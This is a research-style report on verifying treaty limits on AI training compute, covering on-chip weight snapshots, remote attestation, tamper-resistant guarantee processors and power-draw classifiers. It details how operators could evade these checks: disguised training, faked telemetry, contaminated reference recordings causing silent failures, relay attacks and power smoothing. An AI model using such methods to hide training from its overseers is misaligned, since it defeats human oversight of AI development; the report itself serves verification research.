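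The better definition depends on which claim the verifier is checking. The narrow definition may be enough to show that an operator is not training a large model, because every reinforcement learning run still needs machines that compute gradients, and finding them reveals the run. It does not work for a limit on training compute, since most of the chip-hours may be at sites that never compute a gradient. A limit on all computing, regardless of purpose, would avoid this problem because the verifier would not have to classify anything, but it would also restrict ordinary service to customers.

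## Records and attestation on the chip

To connect a rollout site with the machines that train on its output, a verifier needs records that the operator can't make up afterwards. Accelerators could keep these records themselves. The idea comes largely from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that chips occasionally save copies of the weights they hold and that inspectors check a random sample of the chips.

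### Snapshots of the weights

During training, each accelerator's memory holds part of the model's weights, which change at every step. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (built-in software that runs beneath anything the operator installs) interrupts the work at random moments to copy these weights to storage. The timing is random so that the operator can't load harmless weights just before each copy. The operator keeps the copy, and the firmware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reproduce from different data. The firmware then stores the hash where no other software can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

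An inspector can learn very little from one piece of a model, not even how large the training run was. The prover therefore has to save a transcript of every run, including small ones, with the data in order, the settings and full copies of the weights at intervals. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the prover must produce the matching weights and the transcript that leads to them. The two sides then rerun parts of the transcript on machines that both trust and check that the resulting weights approximately match the recorded ones.

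A false transcript should be hard to construct, because the numbers in a snapshot result from one particular sequence of data and updates. But this is the least settled part of the scheme. Researchers have fooled earlier methods of checking training histories, and Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a prover owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s and the limit on a training run is 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Snapshots from before a run reaches the limit can't prove a violation, because the prover could have stopped training there. Shavit therefore aims to catch runs of at least twice the limit and counts only the computation in the second half. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that half takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips running for a year.

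Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. An inspector who reads the last 30 days of records can expect three snapshots, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 percent. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence is then:

(314 ÷ 100,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.3 percent

After *n* inspections, the chance of missing every such chip is about 0.997 to the power *n*. It falls to 10 percent after 771 inspections, or about 64 a month for a year. The prover gains almost nothing by changing the pace. If it does the same computing in one month, it needs about 3,820 chips, and each inspection has a 3.6 percent chance of finding one. The chance of missing them all then falls to 10 percent after 63 inspections in that month.

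In Shavit's figures for other limits, which all assume a 90 percent chance of detection, the task grows quickly as the limit falls.

| Limit (FLOP) | Inspections per year, 100,000 chips | Inspections per year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (GPT-3's training run) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

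The last column matters most for split training. If several companies each contribute a few chips to one run, an inspector who audits them one at a time will probably miss it. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as a single prover and sampling from all the world's chips. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the 9.9 × 10²⁴ limit would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections depends on the size of the forbidden run relative to everything the monitored chips could compute, so enforcing a fixed limit takes more inspections each year as computing capacity grows.

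Reinforcement learning makes the scheme more useful but harder to apply. The machines that generate rollouts also hold weights, so their snapshots would record the frequent updates that distinguish a rollout site from ordinary inference. But these machines usually hold the weights in bfloat16, so the hashes wouldn't match those of the trainer's more precise copy, and the prover would have to document the conversion. Shavit also suggests that provers commit to their training data before a run starts, which makes a false transcript harder to prepare, but it isn't obvious how to do that when the model generates its own data during the run.

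Accelerators also run work that involves no neural network, such as climate models, and Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish this work from neural network workloads. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, so the guarantee covers only the chips that the prover agrees to have monitored. Many of the chips sold before 2023 also lack the necessary security hardware.

### How a chip identifies itself

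The snapshots are only as reliable as the firmware that takes them. A prover could install a version that takes no snapshots, which attestation is supposed to expose.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes how a machine usually records the software it starts. A small piece of trusted code measures the next piece of software, by computing its hash and recording it in protected storage, before handing over control. Each piece measures the next in the same way, and the chain can continue up to the operating system and individual applications. Secure boot is a related protection that makes a device refuse software without the manufacturer's signature. It needs a public key that nobody can overwrite, but no secret on the chip. Remote attestation requires the chip to sign its measurements with a private key, which must stay secret because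 anyone who obtains it can forge reports.

Nvidia fuses this private key into each GPU at the factory, according to the company's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. A post on its developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes how a verifier checks the GPU. The verifier first generates a nonce, a random number used once. The GPU returns a signed report containing its measurements and the nonce, so the operator can't pass off an old report as new. The verifier then checks the chip's certificate and signature and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for the firmware and driver.

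Nvidia developed this for companies that run models on other people's machines. The customer puts its model in a trusted execution environment, where the hardware keeps the machine's owner from reading it, and releases the decryption key only after the report passes. Nvidia advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance. In its own tests of a model with 397 billion weights, throughput fell by between 1 and 7.5 percent depending on the load, so the slowdown is probably not the main obstacle for inference.

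### What the report proves

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in a checked GPU report. They give the chip's model and unique identity, the driver and firmware versions, and whether the measurements match the reference values. They also show whether secure boot is on and whether debugging functions are off. No field gives the running program, the loaded AI model, or the number of operations performed, so a GPU could produce the same report whether it is training or answering customers.

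The verifier can learn more from the server's ordinary processor, whose own report covers the software in the protected environment. If that software is a serving program that can load only one model, identified by hash, and has no code for changing weights, a valid report comes close to proving that the machine runs only that model. If it is a general toolkit such as PyTorch, the machine could be doing almost anything. Baker and colleagues list the general case as an open research problem. Even with verifiable system software, nobody yet has a reliable way to establish which code is running and where the model and data are in memory when the operator is trying to hide this.

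Another limitation is that attestation typically happens once, at startup, according to Nvidia. A report from Monday morning therefore establishes only what the machine loaded that morning. For a record of the whole week, the verifier needs the loaded software to keep a log, and must have approved that software in advance.

The commercial arrangement also assumes that the customer rents the server, chooses the software and wants to keep the owner out. In a treaty, the prover usually owns the server and chooses the software, and the verifier can't see inside. A trusted execution environment on its own would make this worse. Ruiloba Portilla describes two ways to make it useful to the verifier. Production servers can run attested logging software that records everything, which gives strong evidence but is expensive and not always practical at scale. Alternatively, ordinary servers can keep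 untrusted logs while a small attested cluster reruns a random sample of the entries, which is cheaper but can miss rare cheating.

This evidence covers only chips that submit reports, and a few percent of a large site's chips can be enough for a forbidden run. Attestation therefore depends on a reliable register of chips. Shavit proposes building one by tracking every chip from the factory to its owner, with inspectors comparing serial numbers when they sample chips.

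### A separate processor for the checks

FlexHEG, the tamper-resistant processor from the previous section, would move the checking out of the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds one or more AI chips and a general-purpose "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, along with some of the chip's internal state, and it encrypts and signs what leaves the enclosure.

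Scher and Thiergart suggest that, besides counting operations, the guarantee processor could take over several of the jobs described above: saving snapshots of the chip's memory, comparing them with the declared workload and controlling which other chips the accelerator communicates with. Optional rules in its firmware could also restrict what the chip does, which would turn a verification device into an enforcement device. Some owners will object to these restrictions more than to the monitoring.

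According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor needs a reliable clock for rules that involve time, a secure source of random numbers, and protection against attacks that get through the enclosure. In designs where it encrypts the data stream, it also has to keep up with the accelerator, which could be difficult on the fast links inside a pod. Ansari found no published estimate of how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a second processor, and adds that concentrating the checks in one place creates a single point of failure.

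FlexHEG is attractive for split workloads because it doesn't depend on every chipmaker developing its own attestation. The 2025 design calls for a standardized processor, ideally open-source. If AMD, Nvidia and Huawei accelerators all sat beside the same kind of guarantee processor, their records could share one format, and each processor could encrypt data so that only its counterpart at the other site could read it.

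The design is still some way from this. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari still classed FlexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips were in use. On that schedule, wide coverage would arrive in the early 2030s at best.

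### What vendors support in late 2026

NVIDIA, which documents its support most fully, offers confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. On its B200 and B300 servers, encrypted links connect up to eight GPUs. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack extends the protected area to 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to protect a whole rack, which implies that the previous generation's 72-GPU racks do not. NVIDIA has also extended attestation to its newest rack switches and several network devices, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

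AMD advertises similar features for its Helios rack. *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* mentions continuous attestation, device identity, and encrypted memory and interconnects, and a second AMD brochure describes attestation of individual devices. These product claims lack the field-by-field detail that Nvidia publishes, so it is harder to judge what a verifier would receive.

Google uses its TPUs in a service for sensitive personal data. Google says in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) that its sixth-generation and later TPUs offer protection comparable to a trusted execution environment. Machines check each other's reports before they exchange data, and they encrypt the connection. But the reports are for internal use, and Google's systems compare them with Google's own reference values. An outside firm has audited the design, and Google publishes hashes of the application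 software. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made attestation generally available in September 2025, including on machines with AI chips (AWS, 2025). AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* includes machines with Nvidia GPUs and machines with AWS's own Trainium2 chips. The hypervisor, AWS's software for dividing servers among customers, signs the attestation report. The report therefore identifies the software on a rented machine but doesn't carry the AI chip's own signature. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the entries for early boot code, which AWS controls, always hold the same values. This lets AWS update the code safely, but a verifier can't tell from those entries which version ran.

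It is unclear whether Huawei's current Ascend accelerators can produce reports that an outsider could check. This is a serious gap for any agreement that includes China, since Ascend chips are one of the main domestic alternatives to Nvidia's. Chinese operators can use attestation on Nvidia hardware. Alibaba Cloud describes a service in which the GPU signs a report on its hardware and firmware and exchanges only encrypted data with the CPU.

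### One job and many reports

To verify one request in the system that pairs AMD GPUs with Cerebras processors, an inspector would need reports from both kinds of accelerator and from the CPUs that direct them. The inspector would also need evidence that the second machine received the same cache the first one sent, because a valid report from each machine doesn't establish that they worked together. Many accelerators in use neither encrypt nor attest their links, so an operator could divert or replace the data between machines without invalidating either report.

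Even a single server can require attestation from more than one company. In Intel's design for machines with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU, Intel's service checks the CPU and Nvidia's checks the GPU. Ruiloba Portilla notes that there is no universal attestation protocol. Two Nvidia engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), told a conference in June that attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system remains a challenge even within a rack. They also said that implementations are inconsistent across the industry and that it is difficult to bind components together so that an operator can't substitute one for another. In a relay attack, for example, an altered machine forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine machine elsewhere and returns that machine's answer.

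Mutual checks like Google's could help an inspector follow a request from one site to the other. The prefill machine could verify the decode machine's report before sending a cache, and both could sign the cache's hash. The same method could link reinforcement learning sites. A trainer could sign each new version of the weights, and the generating machines could sign a record of which version they used and where they sent the rollouts. These records would show where an output went first, but not what the recipient later did with it.

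At least one working system involves several vendors. Google Cloud (2026) says that Apple's Private Cloud Compute now runs on Google's infrastructure, with Intel and Nvidia as partners. The other companies worked toward Apple's privacy goals for the system. A verifier, by contrast, would ask competing companies, possibly in rival countries, to agree on a standard that none of them needs for its customers.

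### Trusting the chipmaker

The more basic difficulty is that a report is only as trustworthy as whoever issued the key. NVIDIA says the certificates for its devices lead back to a certificate authority that it runs.

If the United States and China inspected each other's datacenters, a Chinese inspector checking an Nvidia GPU in Texas would have to trust an American company, which could issue a genuine certificate for an altered chip or approve firmware that leaves out some of the records. If the company cooperated with its government, the report would contain only what the prover wanted the inspector to see. An American inspector could place more trust in a report from an Nvidia GPU in a Chinese datacenter, but the Chinese operator might suspect the chip of leaking secrets. For Huawei's chips, the two countries' positions are reversed. Either side might also suspect the factory, which could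 change a circuit without the designer's knowledge.

Shavit recommends open-source designs for the part of the chip that holds the keys, so that each side can look for backdoors. By 2023, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt one such design, Caliptra. A verifier also has to confirm that a particular chip matches its published design. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scan of the finished chip with that design among the problems that still need research. The comparison should be easier for a small guarantee processor than for an H100 with 80 billion transistors, which is an argument for FlexHEG independent of its other functions.

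Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken hardware protections of this kind. Ruiloba Portilla notes that vendors don't typically design commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with that access. Google tries to keep attackers away from the hardware, and lists the physical security of its datacenters among the service's protections. This is reasonable against intruders, but under a treaty the possible attacker owns the datacenter and controls its physical security.

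Shavit's scheme assumes that a determined prover can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage. Shavit argues that most such attacks leave marks that would be nearly impossible to hide, especially if the chips have tamper-evident packaging. The same sampling arithmetic then applies to tampering. If a prover altered all 314 chips in the earlier example, inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of sampling at least one of them within about 730 inspections. An attack that left no marks would defeat this safeguard, and a state that had developed one would have good reason to keep it secret.

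Inspectors could also collect evidence that doesn't depend on accurate reports from the accelerator, such as its power draw. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, favors devices on the network cables. Operators could add these devices to existing datacenters, and the devices could be simple enough for both sides to examine.

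## Power draw and chip telemetry as evidence of training

A chip's power draw depends on what it is computing. Each training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and then the optimizer's weight update. These phases load the chip differently, so its power draw rises and dips in a pattern that repeats at every step.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers could probably classify their customers' workloads from billing and usage data they already held. They left open whether such methods would work against a customer trying to hide training. Four studies from 2026 tested this. One used the chip's own sensors, two used a probe on its power cable, and one simulated a meter on the supply to a whole datacenter. An instrument farther from the chip lets the verifier trust less of the operator's equipment but gives a weaker signal.

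### Readings from the chip's own sensors

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used NVML, Nvidia's standard GPU monitoring software, to record nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and how busy the processor was. The readings contain no weights, data or code. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the GPU, whereas a more detailed Nvidia profiling tool adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time.

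They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were AI inference, and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise the training. They divided the readings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each, and used them to build a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer.

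The forest correctly classified 98.2 percent of windows as training or not training. Its false-positive rate was 3 percent, so at a site with 100,000 GPUs running only inference, it might flag about 3,000 at any moment. A verifier could raise the threshold to reduce this number but would then miss more training.

The method also worked on Nvidia GPU models that were left out of its data. When the researchers excluded each of the nine models in turn and tested the forest on the excluded one, accuracy was always above 99 percent. But accuracy often fell below 50 percent when they built the forest from a single consumer GPU and tested it on datacenter GPUs. A verifier would therefore want examples from a range of chips.

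Arithmetic intensity (operations per byte fetched from memory) is not enough on its own to identify training. Of 286 configurations without training measured on an H100, 35 percent had an arithmetic intensity in the same range as training, and some prefill workloads matched training almost exactly. To distinguish these workloads from training, the classifier needs to use how the readings change over time.

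Disguised training was harder to detect. The researchers tested 20 families of disguise, each time leaving one family out of the forest's examples to simulate a method the verifier had not anticipated. Detection averaged 92 percent. It fell below 90 percent for five families, and to 43 percent for the hardest to detect, which the researchers had designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. When the forest had examples of a disguise, it detected all the training disguised that way.

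When several GPUs trained a model together, detection was at least 99.6 percent, even for unfamiliar disguises. This is encouraging because large runs need many GPUs. But the biggest test used eight GPUs in one server, and the researchers did not test inference that served many users at once.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the verifier has a lasting physical advantage because training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. An operator can't avoid this without giving up the weight updates. That is true, but a verifier can use the difference directly only if it knows how many tokens the chip processed, which usually means relying on the operator's declaration.

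The method also depends on accurate readings. An operator who controls the server's software could fake readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need tamper-resistant sensor readings, signatures from a key in the hardware, and attestation of the monitoring software. These protections, described in the previous section, require the same trust in the chipmaker.

For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, the researchers also measured power at the wall with a smart plug. The plug's readings agreed well with the GPU's own figures during ordinary work. In some disguised runs, the plug also recorded other parts of the computer drawing over 100 watts more than usual, which the GPU's sensors could not detect. An independent measurement can therefore add information even when the chip's own readings are accurate.

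### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, moved the measurement outside the chip. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses the magnetic field around a wire, onto the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe took about 10 million readings per second. If the verifier owns the probe and can keep the operator away from it, the operator can change the readings only by changing what the GPU does.

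The researchers made 930 five-second recordings. They recorded each of 17 open-weight language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, during inference and three kinds of training. The rest covered 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. A pair of random forests first classified the work as AI or non-AI, then classified the AI work as training or inference. Accuracy was 97 percent on language models that had not been used to build the forests, compared with 55 percent for always guessing the most common class.

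The optimizer's update was the clearest sign of training. Memory speed limits the update, so power draw drops briefly after the heavy arithmetic of the forward and backward passes. Almost all of the signal was below 20 kilohertz. Reducing the sampling rate 256-fold lowered accuracy only to 95 percent, which suggests that a much cheaper instrument would be enough.

They then tried four disguises, again leaving each one out of the forests' examples in turn. Detection stayed at or above 99 percent for three. For the fourth it fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on how they sampled the models, and adding a rule that detects the optimizer's dip raised it to at least 98 percent. But they wrote that rule with this disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the rule would detect unfamiliar ones. They reported the effect on training speed for four models, in which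 the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary full fine-tuning.

All of the inference recordings were forward passes over a block of text, much like prefill, with no decoding. This made the test harder in one way, since prefill resembles training more than decode does, but it also means the 97 percent figure doesn't cover decode.

### Checking a chip against its declaration

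These classifiers need examples of training, and they work best against disguises that the verifier has anticipated. Scher and Thiergart had suggested another approach, in which the verifier records permitted work on the operator's own chips and later investigates anything that looks different. An operator who wanted to hide training would have to imitate that work closely.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) called this a signature check and tested it on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work consisted of prefill, decode and idle time. Kimpson used an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly divides the data at random. An unusual five-second window takes fewer divisions to separate from the rest, so it gets a higher score. Kimpson built the forest without any examples of training workloads.

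Kimpson then set a threshold so that 5 percent of windows from separate recordings of decode and idle time scored above it. The monitor checked a new, overlapping window every second and started an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

On the test day, Kimpson hid training inside declared inference 188 times, for between 5 seconds and 4 minutes each time, and the monitor caught every episode. The median detection delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. The check also flagged at least 99.9 percent of the individual windows tested from other disguised runs.

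The monitor also raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for almost all of that time. The test included just 28 minutes of decode and no prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate could be as high as 6.3 per hour. Even at one alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 GPUs would generate about 11,000 alarms per hour, so a verifier would need some way to combine or filter them before sending inspectors.

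A conventional classifier built on the same GPU also caught all 188 episodes, but it needed examples of training and raised three alarms on the decode recordings. The signature check's main advantage is that it requires less advance knowledge.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation.

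These results also come from a small experiment, using a model with 168 million weights, far fewer than a commercial language model has. The margin was thin, with declared windows scoring between 0.39 and 0.68 and the undeclared work between 0.66 and 0.71. Kimpson did not test the kind of disguise that had worked best in the two earlier studies, or adjust any of the disguises to beat the monitor. A state could be expected to use that kind of disguise and to adjust its disguises to beat the monitor.

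### Loud and silent failures

The verifier's reference consists of one set of recordings that defines normal work for the forest and another that sets the threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when something is missing from one or both sets.

| Work that defines normal | Work that sets the threshold | Result for hidden training | Result for declared work | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
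| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | Caught all 188 episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode | Decode | Alarm already on at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time | Loud |
| Decode | Decode, idle | Missed all 188 episodes | No alarms on decode or idle | Silent |

A loud failure occurs when declared work is missing from both parts. The monitor then raises alarms whenever that work runs, which makes it useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong.

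In a silent failure, the work is missing from the definition of normal but present in the recordings that set the threshold. The forest gives the work high scores because it differs from that definition, and those scores raise the threshold. In Kimpson's test, adding idle time in this way raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, which was above the scores of the hidden training. The monitor therefore gave no alert, the same result as at a site that was following the rules.

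An operator could also cause a silent failure deliberately by training while the verifier records the reference. Even a small amount of training in that reference could hide some later training without adding false alarms.

Verifiers can test for silent failures by running work that they know is training. The monitor in the last row of the table flagged only 0.17 percent of this work, so the test would have exposed the failure immediately. However, in one case where training had contaminated the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged over 99 percent of ordinary training but missed a disguised run completely. The known training therefore has to resemble whatever the operator might be hiding, so the verifier still has to anticipate disguises to some extent.

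Preventing contamination is safer. Inspectors would have to ensure that the operator runs only the declared work during the recording, much as they would have to confirm that a template warhead is genuine. Baker and colleagues proposed making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware. This would solve the trust problem, but the recordings would then have to match the operator's chips closely enough.

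The verifier also needs recordings from several days. A reference that Kimpson built from a few minutes of decode on one day flagged 29 percent of decode windows from other days, compared with 11 percent of those from the rest of the same run.

### The rhythm of training at a facility meter

A large site would need a huge number of probes to monitor every GPU. One meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install and guard. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulations to test whether such a meter could detect a large training run.

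Their method relies on synchronous training, in which all the machines compute at the same time and then exchange gradients. Power draw falls during each exchange because the processors are mostly waiting. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating. In the simulations, the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at irregular times.

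In a real training run, the frequency of the oscillation in power draw drifts. Every step has to wait for the slowest GPU, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can change the pace for minutes or hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a signal as its frequency changes, rather than looking for a strong oscillation at one fixed frequency.

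The tracker divides five minutes of meter readings into overlapping 16-second frames. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz (cycles per second). It then chooses one frequency in each frame so that the resulting path has the highest possible score:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the number of the frequency chosen in frame j, counting from lowest to highest. L is the natural logarithm of the oscillation's strength at that frequency divided by the median strength in the frame. The second sum penalizes changes in frequency between frames, and the researchers set λ to 1.

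For example, an oscillation 20 times as strong as the median adds 3.0 to the total before averaging, and moving to the next frequency subtracts 1. Training's signal is strong enough to outweigh these penalties, so the path can follow it as it drifts. Inference also produces strong oscillations at times, but they are scattered across the frequencies, and the penalties for connecting them exceed what they add. The tracker reports training when V exceeds about 0.91, which happened at only 1 percent of simulated sites without a large training run.

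At that false-alarm rate, the tracker detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, even with the largest simulated drift. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent when the rhythm was steady, almost as many as the tracker, but only 23 percent with moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings per second, and each reading can average the power over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cancels out the high and low phases of a one-second cycle, and detection falls to about 32 percent. Two readings per second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out faster changes. With a sharp filter, it would need about 3.4 readings per second.

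This is a modest requirement, but operators' existing equipment may not meet it. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a Meta datacenter where the racks' power supplies average their readings over one second and the monitoring system records them every few seconds. A verifier would probably have to install a separate meter, which would be necessary anyway if the operator might tamper with the operator's meter.

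The researchers also simulated eight kinds of disguise. The strongest hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the verifier would still catch at least 87 percent of training runs disguised this way, with a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm per run. Longer observation would not help against most of the other disguises.

The most effective disguises made learning less efficient, though they did not slow the machines down. In experiments with a 30-million-weight model, the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. If this held for large models, the 174,000 accelerator-day run from the first section would need 336,000 to 639,000 accelerator-days and be harder to fit into a gap in the site's records.

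All the power traces in the study were synthetic. The training simulation uses published measurements, but the researchers built the inference simulation themselves and have not checked it against real power data. They plan to measure a real multi-GPU training run but don't yet have the equipment.

The assumption of a one-second cycle is another reason for caution. In a rack power trace that Jensen and colleagues analyzed, the largest dips were about 22 seconds apart. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) shows a GPU trace with a cycle of about 20 seconds. Both cycles are too slow for the tracker's frequency range, as are the ten-second training steps in earlier examples. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier could include lower frequencies by using longer frames, but they did not test how well that works.

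Some work that isn't training has a similar rhythm. The researchers simulated five such loads, including regular bursts of inference requests and an oscillating power controller. They also tested three more elaborate classifiers, and each labeled all five as training in at least 97 percent of traces. An inspector would therefore need other evidence to establish that a model was being trained.

### Power smoothing and batteries

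Operators have good reasons to remove the rhythm from training's power draw even if they have nothing to hide. Power plants can't adjust their output within a fraction of a second, and sudden swings in demand can damage generators and transformers. Jensen and colleagues report that some new datacenter projects have been refused because of the instability training could cause.

At its 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs, Meta reduces the swings with a program that runs dummy calculations during quiet moments. Ardestani and colleagues report that the program completely removed the training pulses from the site's power draw and reduced performance by less than 3 percent.

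Other operators use energy storage. xAI installed Tesla's Megapack batteries at its Colossus datacenter, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI training load fluctuations at gigawatt scale risk of power grid blackout*. NVIDIA puts storage in the power supplies of its GB300 racks and says this can reduce peak grid demand by up to 30 percent. Jensen and colleagues say the capacitors in these racks handle only changes lasting up to 60 milliseconds. The low-power phase of the one-second training cycle lasts roughly 200 to 450 milliseconds, so the capacitors alone would probably not hide it.

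*EasyRider* describes a prototype that handles longer power swings with a filter and a battery in the rack. In tests, the prototype spread an 80 percent drop in power over about 30 seconds. A later paper by the same team, *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026), puts the parts for a 10-kilowatt prototype at $3,500, or about $420 for each 1.2-kilowatt accelerator. Batteries wear out with constant use. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) favors supercapacitors for swings shorter than a second because they tolerate very frequent charging.

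These costs make it harder to argue that hiding training is expensive. The extra 93 to 267 percent applies to an operator who changes how the model trains. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate energy storage, but they acknowledge that a large enough store could flatten the load without slowing training, though the operator would have to buy and maintain it. A verifier also couldn't treat a flat load as suspicious, since the grid operator may have asked for it.

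If a datacenter uses batteries to smooth out the power swings from training, the verifier can install a meter between the batteries and the accelerators. A meter on the battery itself would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. However, if each rack has its own battery, the verifier needs a meter in every rack and loses much of the convenience of measuring at the building's supply.

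Software smoothing is a harder problem because it changes the power draw of the accelerator itself, so moving the meter doesn't help. In the simulations, the tracker still detected every run when the operator raised the power draw during the quiet phases, but Meta's system may smooth the load more thoroughly. None of these studies tested the tracker on power data from a site that uses such a system, or checked whether a fast probe on the GPU's cable could still detect the optimizer's update.

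### Prefill pools, changing roles and other chips

Splitting inference across machines makes false alarms more likely. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a dedicated prefill pool may produce a power cycle at the facility meter that resembles training, and that offline batch inference could do the same.

Chip-level classifiers have similar trouble with prefill. Kimpson used Gargiulo and Kulp's data to rebuild two versions of their classifier and tested them on new recordings. The version trained with examples of disguised training flagged 100 percent of declared prefill as training. The version trained without them flagged only 2.4 percent, but it completely missed one of the three hidden runs in that test. The rebuilt classifiers were less accurate than the originals, and the equipment differed somewhat, so these figures may exaggerate the problem. They still suggest that making a classifier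 more sensitive to hidden training could cause it to constantly flag an ordinary prefill cluster like Moonshot's.

The signature check can avoid flagging prefill if its reference for normal work includes prefill. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the monitor flagged all of it. With prefill included, the monitor flagged 1 of 170 windows, although those same windows had helped define normal work. A chip that changes role therefore needs a reference for each role. This applies to the machines that Moonshot's scheduler switches between prefill and decode, and to the GPUs that operators move between jobs in NVIDIA's system with Cerebras.

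One monitor can cover several roles, but it then accepts any of them at any time. To check that a declared decode pool ran only decode, the verifier would need a separate reference for that role and an up-to-date schedule from the operator. Kimpson tested one model under a limited set of conditions, but a commercial operator may serve many models with different prompt lengths and levels of demand, so collecting enough recordings could also become a burden.

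In reinforcement learning, power measurements can help find the machines that update the weights, but they can't distinguish rollouts from ordinary inference. Rollouts that the operator declares as inference will probably pass a signature check.

Training may also be harder to detect from a facility meter when rollouts are generated in the same building. In the INTELLECT-3 run, only 27 percent of the GPUs were training. The simulated tracker still worked when the main training run drew as little as a fifth of the AI power, but the rest of that load was smaller training and fine-tuning runs, so the result may not hold at a site where most machines are generating rollouts.

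The facility method also assumes that the machines train in step. When the researchers simulated a run with much looser timing, the more elaborate classifiers detected it in 47 to 100 percent of traces, depending on the classifier. Asynchronous reinforcement learning may fall between these two cases, since the training machines still synchronize with each other but may have to wait for rollouts.

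Every accelerator in these four studies was an Nvidia GPU. Rahman and Tajdari list AMD and Huawei GPUs, Google's TPUs, and Amazon's Inferentia and Trainium chips as untested, and none of the studies tested Cerebras processors either. The two cable studies each used a single H200 from the same hosting company. Kimpson and colleagues used a real GPU, an A100, only to measure the overhead of disguising training.

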